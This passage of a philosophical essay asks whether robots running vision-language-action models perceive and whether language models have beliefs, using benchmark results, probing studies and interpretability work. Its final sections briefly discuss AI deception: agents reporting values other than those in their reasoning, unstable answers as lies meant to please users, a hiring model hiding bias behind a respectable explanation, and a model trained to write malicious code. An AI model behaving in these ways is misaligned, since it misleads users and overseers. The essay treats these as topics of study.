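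Many newer systems add a separate network for movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. Four billion belong to a vision-language model, and most of the rest to an "action expert", which takes that model's activations as input and produces a short series of movements. The system receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". It learned from human demonstrations, videos of people, and robots' failed attempts, with labels for quality and mistakes. The paper reports that the model folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with the same robot, although its training included no examples of that robot folding laundry.

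Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines two models. A planner breaks a request such as "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" into steps, and an action model turns each step into movements, sometimes after writing out a short thought such as "move the gripper to the left". The same action model controls three kinds of robot. Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2, picked objects up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%, according to Google's figures in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (November 2026) announced what the company calls its most capable model of this kind.

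### A cup at two distances

Gripping a cup gives a simple test of size constancy. The width of an object's image depends on its real width and its distance from the camera:

image width = focal length × real width / distance

To a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a cup 6 cm wide spans 600 × 0.06 / 0.5 = 72 pixels at 0.5 m and 36 pixels at 1 m. A cup half as wide also spans 36 pixels at 0.5 m.

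| Cup | Distance | Image width | Right grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 0.5 m | 72 pixels | 6 cm |
| 6 cm | 1 m | 36 pixels | 6 cm |
| 3 cm | 0.5 m | 36 pixels | 3 cm |

If a robot set its gripper to the right width in all three cases before touching the cup, its movements would depend on the cup's size and not just on the size of the cup's image. To do this, it would need information about the cup's distance, perhaps from a second camera or from the cup's position on the table.

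But a robot could pick up all three cups without any of this. It could open its gripper fully, move it around the cup and close it until it met resistance. The fingers would end up 6 cm apart around the larger cup because the cup stopped them. A robot trained only on 6 cm cups could also use the same grip every time. So researchers would have to measure the grip before contact and test the robot on cups of unfamiliar sizes.

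Even a robot that grips an object correctly might be using a laser rangefinder and a line of code that multiplies the object's width in the image by its distance. By Burge's standard, we would have no more reason to mention accuracy here than with the thermostat that subtracts 6.

A robot's mistakes could be better evidence than a high success rate. Suppose a robot judges distance from the apparent size of the table, and someone puts the 6 cm cup on a table twice the usual size, 1 m away. The robot would treat the cup as 0.5 m away, calculate its width as 36 × 0.5 / 600 = 0.03 m, and hit the cup with its half-closed gripper. We could explain the error by a process that finds the right width at ordinary tables, much as we explain why coal looks white under a hidden lamp. A follower of Burge could still ask whether the explanation needs the idea of an accurate state or only the formula.

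### What happens when the camera moves?

No test described here measures the grip in this way, but several change what reaches the robot's cameras. Fei and colleagues tested ten models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. They changed one aspect of the task at a time and kept the goal the same. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which four of the models succeeded.

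| Model | No change | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

Changes to the camera and to the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. Some camera changes resembled the cup case because they moved the camera up to twice as far away, shrinking every object's image by up to half. The scores in the table combine results for these changes with results for changes in camera angle.

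These failures don't prove that the models lack size or shape constancy. People who put on prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, miss when they reach for a cup, though they still see its size and shape. They improve with practice, which the models didn't get. A new starting pose leaves the cup's appearance almost unchanged, so failures from that change probably have more to do with movement than with vision. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Many models specify movements in coordinates fixed to the room, so the same action, such as moving towards the handle, can require very different numbers when the camera or arm starts elsewhere.

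A robot's success after researchers move its main camera can also mislead, because many robots have a second camera on the wrist that stays put. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blocks the wrist camera in its tests so that models can't use its unchanged view as a shortcut.

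The models also relied on where things usually were. They often still succeeded with extra objects on the table, but did much worse when the target was in a new place. This suggests they had partly learned to reach for a position. A robot that reaches for the usual place may succeed thousands of times without responding to the cup.

### Do later systems close the gap?

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new recordings varied the camera position but not the starting pose, so the model improved most on the variation it was trained on. The training and test camera angles also differed by only 5 degrees. A person who knows how big a cup is doesn't usually need practice from each new angle.

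*RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0, a model trained only on the ordinary tasks. Its success rate fell from 96.75% on those tasks to 80.03% on the altered ones, although it handled new lighting and backgrounds well. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. The next table compares these two more recent systems with two already mentioned.

| System | New starting pose | Camera moved |
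|---|---|---|
| Retrained OpenVLA-OFT | 30.3% | 92.8% |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| *ΔWAM* | 96.2% | 60.9% |

None of the four scored above 70% on both. Progress on lighting doesn't guarantee progress on geometry. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a small model's success rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points under new lighting, but it fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. However, according to *RoboSeed*, the kinds of change differ in difficulty, so a lower score for cameras might partly reflect larger changes.

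Two newer benchmarks apply each change at different sizes. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, changed only the robot's hardware and setup. The average success rate of eight models fell from 93.2% to 76.7% with medium changes and to 50.9% with the largest. Again, moving the main camera did the most harm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images and delayed commands. The models succeeded in 79–97% of ordinary attempts and 40–63% of disturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera's view was the worst disturbance.

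The two teams got different results when they gave the models false information about the robot's position. Cui and colleagues misreported the arm's position by up to 5 cm, and success hardly changed. They suggest that the models locate the arm by sight. Chen and colleagues corrupted the reported position of the robot's hand, and success fell to an average of 39% of its usual level. Both teams tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size or form of the errors might. Until this is resolved, the result from Cui and colleagues is weak evidence that these robots generally see where their arms are.

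These benchmarks are simulations and mostly cover models that their developers have released. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports tests on real robots, but the visual changes it lists are to backgrounds, lighting, textures and distracting objects, not camera position. According to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, robots running the November model sorted car parts with 96% success in a Mercedes-Benz pilot. That result doesn't show how the robots would do if someone knocked a camera out of place.

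### Does the whole robot act?

Even if a later robot passes all these tests, how it acts may also matter, because Burge connects perception with action. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his description of the relevant kind of action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism". It has to come from the individual's central capacities for behaviour, not just from one of its subsystems. Ana's reaching for a cup meets this condition, but the kick of her leg when a doctor taps her knee presumably doesn't.

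A robot that closes its gripper whenever something touches a sensor is more like the knee-jerk reflex. A robot that finds a cup, moves a box out of the way and then picks the cup up has a better claim to be acting, because many of its parts work together towards one goal. It could still count as acting if one model plans and another controls the movements, since Ana also plans without controlling each muscle.

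But the parts have to affect each other in the right way. Fei and colleagues told models to pick up a different object from the one in the original task, and success fell almost to zero. One model still picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter. The instruction that should have set the goal had little effect on the movement, so it is hard to describe the movement as the whole system's attempt to get the butter. Developers report that π0.7 and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* follow unfamiliar instructions much better than earlier models, which strengthens the case that they act as wholes.

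It can also be unclear what counts as the individual. Innovation Post reports that the planner released with Gemini Robotics 2 can coordinate several robots. If one planner directs three arms, we might count one individual with three arms or three separate individuals. Burge's account of perception doesn't require us to settle every such case, but we would need to know whose actions a camera was guiding before we could say who perceived the cup.

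### Whose functions does a robot have?

Burge also says that perception helps individuals fulfil their basic functions, such as eating, navigating and mating. These functions help determine which possible cause of a stimulus an animal perceives, so a robot with no functions of its own would need something else to help determine what it perceives.

One answer is that a robot has only the functions its makers and owners give it. A kettle is for boiling water because people want hot water, and nothing goes well or badly for the kettle. Likewise, a robot that drops a cup fails its owner but is no worse off itself. Even when it returns to its charger, it does so because its owner wants it ready for work. But a hungry animal needs food whether or not anyone else wants it to eat.

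The other answer is that a robot's functions can be its own even if its makers' purposes explain why it has them. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but herding is now the dogs' own function. Training can likewise give a network functions if it keeps the internal states that helped the robot succeed. A robot that recharges when its battery runs low also keeps itself going, as an animal does by eating.

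The sheepdog only partly supports this answer, because a dog also eats, sleeps and avoids danger for its own sake. The robot's training also matters. A model that learns to imitate recordings is rewarded for predicting the recorded movements, whether or not its own gripper would have closed on anything, so its function might be to copy movements. If training rewards completed tasks, the model's function is more plausibly to pick up cups. RIPT-VLA, one of the models that Fei and colleagues tested, had a final training stage of this kind.

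Functions that come from training could help to determine what a robot perceives. A gripper can hold a cup only if it fits around the cup's sides, so success depends on the solid cup and not just on a patch of the image. But these functions may not be enough if Burge's condition requires an individual with needs. In that case, a robot could have every constancy an animal has, including the ability to separate a cup's size from its distance, and still not perceive because it isn't alive or because nothing matters to it. Burge's evidence comes from animals, which have both constancies and needs, so it can't show whether a system with only constancies would perceive.

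### From cups to Napoleon and inflation

Suppose a robot perceives, and its language model first learned from text alone. The robot would meet the own-perception requirement only if its representations of things it has never seen were based on what it has perceived.

A robot that perceives would directly perceive only a limited range of things, since on Burge's view even representing something *as* a teacup takes capacities beyond the perceptual system. Perception also isn't enough for inheriting names from other people. Burge thinks bees perceive, but bees don't have beliefs about Napoleon. The robot would need to connect what it sees with what its language model has learned.

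*Can Large Language Models Think?* (Chalmers, 2023) gives vision-language-action models as examples of extended language models with sensory grounding. Chalmers thinks that a being without senses could not apply spatial concepts such as *tall* and *large*. A robot that perceived sizes might use the sentence "Napoleon was 168 cm tall" to choose, from a row of unfamiliar doorways, the lowest one that Napoleon could have walked through upright. Its understanding of "168 cm tall" would then draw on its own perception, whereas its text-only predecessor's could not.

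A robot body helps less with the name "Napoleon". Seeing a cup could help the robot single him out in Strawson's doubled universe, as the emperor who lived on the same planet as *this* cup. But the robot would still rely on what people wrote to know that there was such an emperor. Under Williams's requirement of success relevance, anchoring doesn't automatically spread from cups to Napoleon either. The match between the robot's states and the sizes of cups could explain why it grips them well, but whatever structure it has for French emperors plays no part in that.

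Handling a cup helps the robot even less with inflation. If a cup costs €4.00 one year and €4.20 the next, its price has risen 5%, but it looks the same. The robot could read both price tags, but its predecessor could have received the same prices as text. To understand inflation, the robot would need to know what money is and how people use it. People also learn most of this through language, but they have usually handled money and bought things, and a robot that only picks up cups has done neither.

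Two copies of the language model could answer a question about inflation by exactly the same process, even if only one were connected to a robot that perceives cups. Physically identical thinkers can have different thoughts, as in the arthritis case, where the difference comes from how other people use the word. Seeing cups doesn't affect what "inflation" means in this way. Anyone who says that only the connected copy represents inflation has to explain how seeing cups could make that difference.

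## What does the threshold imply for saying that an AI system believes something?

Representing something is not the same as believing it. On Burge's account, Ana's visual perception of the kettle on her table already represents it, and her belief about the kettle is a further state that she can reason with. If a model produced the sentence "The kettle on your table is hot" for Ana, we would naturally say that it believes her kettle is hot, which attributes more to the model than representing the kettle.

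The same distinction applies inside a language model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations drive some of what these models do, but leaves open whether any of them are beliefs. Yetman counts a state as a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system can use this information to behave robustly, and the state is part of the mechanism behind the behaviour. A state that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural could meet these conditions by making the model write "are" instead of "is", but it would be odd to conclude that the model believes the noun is plural.

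### What does belief add?

A person's beliefs and desires together guide what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version of this idea, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. If Ana believes the kettle is hot and wants to move it, she picks up a cloth. If she wants tea, she doesn't switch it on again. Her beliefs also have to fit together reasonably well, so she can't easily believe both that the kettle is hot and that it is safe to hold in her bare hands.

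Beliefs should respond to evidence too. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that you have a belief only if you ought to change it when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. A state that a system can't revise is therefore not a belief. This seems to rule out beliefs in language models, because their weights usually stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still adapt during a conversation. If Ana adds that she boiled the kettle yesterday, the model can withdraw its warning. They accept that Helton's argument might still rule out beliefs stored in the weights, leaving only temporary ones in the activations.

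A model that met the perceptual threshold might still have no beliefs, and failing it would rule out beliefs about the kettle only if the own-perception requirement applies to belief.

### Which theories of belief include a threshold?

A perceptual threshold fits most easily into representationalism, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended. On this view, to believe that the kettle is hot is to have an internal state that represents it as hot and plays the right causal role. If only perceivers can have such a state, a system without perception can't have the belief.

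Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations, and that a lack of senses doesn't prevent this. One of their replies is that a barometer's reading can represent a coming storm that didn't cause it, because falling air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable model, like Chalmers's pure thinker/talker, could form hypotheses about what produced its text. In support, they cite Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences from hidden processes and found internal states that matched the structure of those processes.

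These replies answer someone who demands a simple causal link between kettles and states about kettles. They are less effective against a follower of Burge, who would say that the barometer only registers the pressure, and that a match in structure does not settle what a state is about. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions to some degree, so their threshold is much lower than Burge's.

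They are less sure that models have the dispositions to act that belief requires. Coding agents break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail, which looks like acting on beliefs about the code. But their goals come from a user's prompt, and they usually start each session with no memory of the last. Neither point seems decisive, since Ana can also work towards a goal her employer set, and people with severe memory loss still have beliefs. Inconsistent answers are a more serious problem. If a model says yes to both "Is the kettle hot?" and "Is the kettle cold?", no single belief about the kettle explains its answers.

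Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett require only that beliefs explain a system's behaviour well, so they set no perceptual threshold, although instability counts against belief on their view too.

Dispositionalists hold a similar view. For Ruth Barcan Marcus, to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to think and feel, such as Ana's disposition to be surprised if the kettle turns out to be cold. He accepts that someone can have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief, and that there may then be no simple answer to whether they believe it. A model might warn people about the kettle and draw the right conclusions without feeling anything. It would then have only some of the dispositions, and its lack of senses would matter only if that affected which ones it had.

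Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute much more to models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that Cappelen and Dever start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a model answered a question, we are justified in saying it has beliefs. A sceptic could argue in the other direction, from a lack of beliefs to a lack of answers. We also say that a calculator gives answers, but if we are sure it has no beliefs, we conclude that it doesn't answer in the full sense.

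Many sceptics think models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people keep track of the truth about many things. Similarly, tracking the truth might help a model predict text. This reply defeats the sceptics' argument but doesn't show that any model has beliefs.

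Other sceptics treat talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction, or as shorthand, as when we say that a chess program "thinks" it is losing. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, compares a language model with city maps and other models that people use to learn about things. He concludes that a language model represents the kinds of text its makers consider appropriate, not the world directly, and that when we talk to a chatbot we take part in a fiction. Within the fiction, an assistant believes that Ana's kettle is hot, much as Othello believes that Desdemona is unfaithful.

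### Can researchers find a marker of truth?

We can test how confident people are by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings, and money may not motivate it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false. To count as belief-like, this state should meet four conditions, each of which comes in degrees: it should be reasonably accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model in producing its text.

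Early probes seemed to meet the standard of accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and the probes did well on their data. But the data included no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. A probe that had learned only that "Paris" goes with "capital of France" would make this mistake, because it would also mark "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

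Coherence means that the marker should respect logic and shouldn't depend on wording. If it gives probabilities, then

P(the kettle is hot) + P(the kettle is not hot) = 1

A marker that gave a sentence 0.9 and its negation 0.8 would fail a test of coherence, since the two should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used this kind of constraint to train a probe without labels for which sentences were true. But sentences that are true in a story are also consistent with each other, so a probe could pass the test by detecting what is true in the story. Coherence alone therefore can't settle whether fictionalists about AI beliefs or those who think the beliefs are real are right.

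A uniform marker would work the same way for cities, plants and kettles. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They require uniformity partly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where no one knows the right answer. A model with a different marker for each subject might still track the truth, but its beliefs would be much harder to find.

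To test whether a model uses the supposed marker, researchers can edit it, as they edited the Othello network's representation of the board. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should choose the newspaper. This would be better evidence than a change in how the model labels the sentence, because it would show that the marker affects decisions.

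Millière and Buckner's survey repeats the verdict that current methods fall short of these standards. But the probe results it cites are from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about today's models. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a belief should change over time. A marker could meet all four standards and still not change when Ana corrected the model, so sensitivity to evidence needs a separate test.

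Measuring degrees of belief is no easier. Keeling and Street, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, object to reading confidence from the probabilities of words. If a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 and "scalding" 0.3 as the next word, it may still be more than 60% confident that the kettle is hot, because scalding kettles are hot too. Asking the model how confident it is, or asking the same question many times, also has problems, because the answers depend partly on chance and on the settings used to generate text.

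### Concepts that a model reasons with

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for concepts that a model can put into words and also uses silently in reasoning. For each word, the researchers found the direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

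A model can use the same internal state for several tasks. After a model read a passage in Spanish, replacing its internal state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its example of a famous author in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in fluent Spanish. Beliefs are also available for many kinds of reasoning, so this is good evidence that models have states that play part of the role of belief.

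An active concept is not evidence of a truth marker, because a concept is neither true nor false. The concept "hot" could be active while a model considers whether the kettle is hot, denies that it is, or imagines a hot kettle. In the study, when researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" became active, but the model had no reason to believe that there was an orange anywhere. To find a belief, researchers would have to separate what a model accepts from what it merely represents.

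### One kettle, three sources

Now suppose the model has one of three reasons for telling Ana that her kettle is hot. She may have written that it boiled two minutes ago, sent a photograph of it steaming, or attached a thermometer that returns "kettle: 94 C". The table shows whether the model believes the kettle is hot according to each view.

| View | Text only | Photograph | Thermometer reading |
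|---|---|---|---|
| Belief requires the system's own perception | No | Only if the whole system perceives | Not from text readings alone |
| Representationalism without that requirement | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Interpretationism | If this explains its behaviour | If this explains its behaviour | If this explains its behaviour |
| Dispositionalism | To some degree | To some degree | To some degree |
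| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fictionalism | Only in the fiction | Only in the fiction | Only in the fiction |

The source changes the verdict only on the first view. Even on that view, the photograph doesn't show the kettle's temperature, so a system that perceived the steam would have to infer that the kettle was hot, as Ana does from across the room. The thermometer gives a more exact temperature, but someone who requires perception can say that it helps only a system that already perceives, as the nurse reading a display does.

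Goldstein and Levinstein's position belongs in the second row. They think the model may well represent the kettle as hot in all three cases, but that we don't yet know whether its dispositions to act are stable enough for belief. The photograph removes the objection that the model has no senses, but does little to show that its dispositions are stable.

Interpretationists and dispositionalists would judge whether the model believes the kettle is hot by what it does next. Ana could ask whether a child may carry the kettle, or whether she can put it in a plastic bag. She could then give the model evidence that the kettle is cold, by writing that she got the day wrong, sending a photograph of her bare hand resting on it, or letting the model take a new reading of 18 °C. If the model changed both its description and its advice each time, a belief about the kettle would explain its behaviour well.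 If it still called the kettle hot but told her to pick it up with bare hands, that explanation would be much weaker.

### Error, lie or neither?

If the kettle is cold, the model's sentence is false on every view, because the English words have the same meaning whether or not the model believes them. Ana can say that the answer was wrong, and that she shouldn't rely on it, without deciding what the model believes.

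It is harder to say whether the model itself made an error. Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether a false internal state caused a wrong output. They apply it to grammar, but it would work for the kettle if researchers had a reliable probe and a theory of what the state was about. If the probe read "hot", researchers could shift the activations to "cold" and see whether the answer changed. If it did, the model probably gave a false answer because it misrepresented the kettle. If the probe instead read "cold", the model had the right information and something else caused the false answer.

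This second case need not be a lie. Yetman points out that someone holding an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. An accurate state could likewise lead to false answers because of a fault in how the model uses it. Yang and colleagues found agents that wrote down the right value in their reasoning and then gave the user the wrong one, which could be a fault of this kind. Ana might also have asked for a story about a hot kettle. A lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. To call the model's answer a lie, we would need evidence that the model gave it because it was false and would mislead her.

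Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's unstable answers might be lies that serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. This is possible, but it needs evidence beyond the instability itself. Otherwise we could explain any contradiction as a lie, and no behaviour would count against the claim that the model has beliefs.

The views differ on who could be lying. If belief about the world requires perception, a text-only model can't lie about the kettle, though it might still lie about a sum if mathematical belief needs no perception. Cappelen and Dever can say that the model literally lied if it had the right intention. For a fictionalist, only the character lies, as Iago does in *Othello*. Ruyant adds that these fictions can have real effects when people adopt them as their own. For example, if the kettle's manufacturer printed the model's sentence as safety advice, the manufacturer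 would be making the claim and would be responsible for it.

We can also use a thinner notion than belief. According to Millière and Buckner, Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which resemble beliefs and desires without having every feature of the human versions. For the kettle, a thin version might be a state that varies with the evidence about its temperature and guides the model's answers and advice. Several claims about honesty would survive this change:

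- A model's answer matches, or fails to match, the state that guides its other answers.
- The reasons it gives for a decision are, or aren't, the ones that produced the decision. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is a model that interviews job candidates and might hide the influence of race or gender behind a respectable explanation.
- The model had information that it left out of its answer.

Researchers can investigate these claims even if Burge's followers are right that the states only register patterns in text, because the claims compare a model's states with its outputs. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the words "secretly" and "trick" were active inside a model that its developers had trained to write malicious code. This is a useful warning sign, but "trick" might also be active in a model that had noticed someone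 else's trick, so researchers would still have to test how these words affected the code.

The claim that a model is sincere is harder to defend. A sincere person says what they believe and means to do so, so we wouldn't call a thermostat sincere even if its display always matched the state that controls the furnace.
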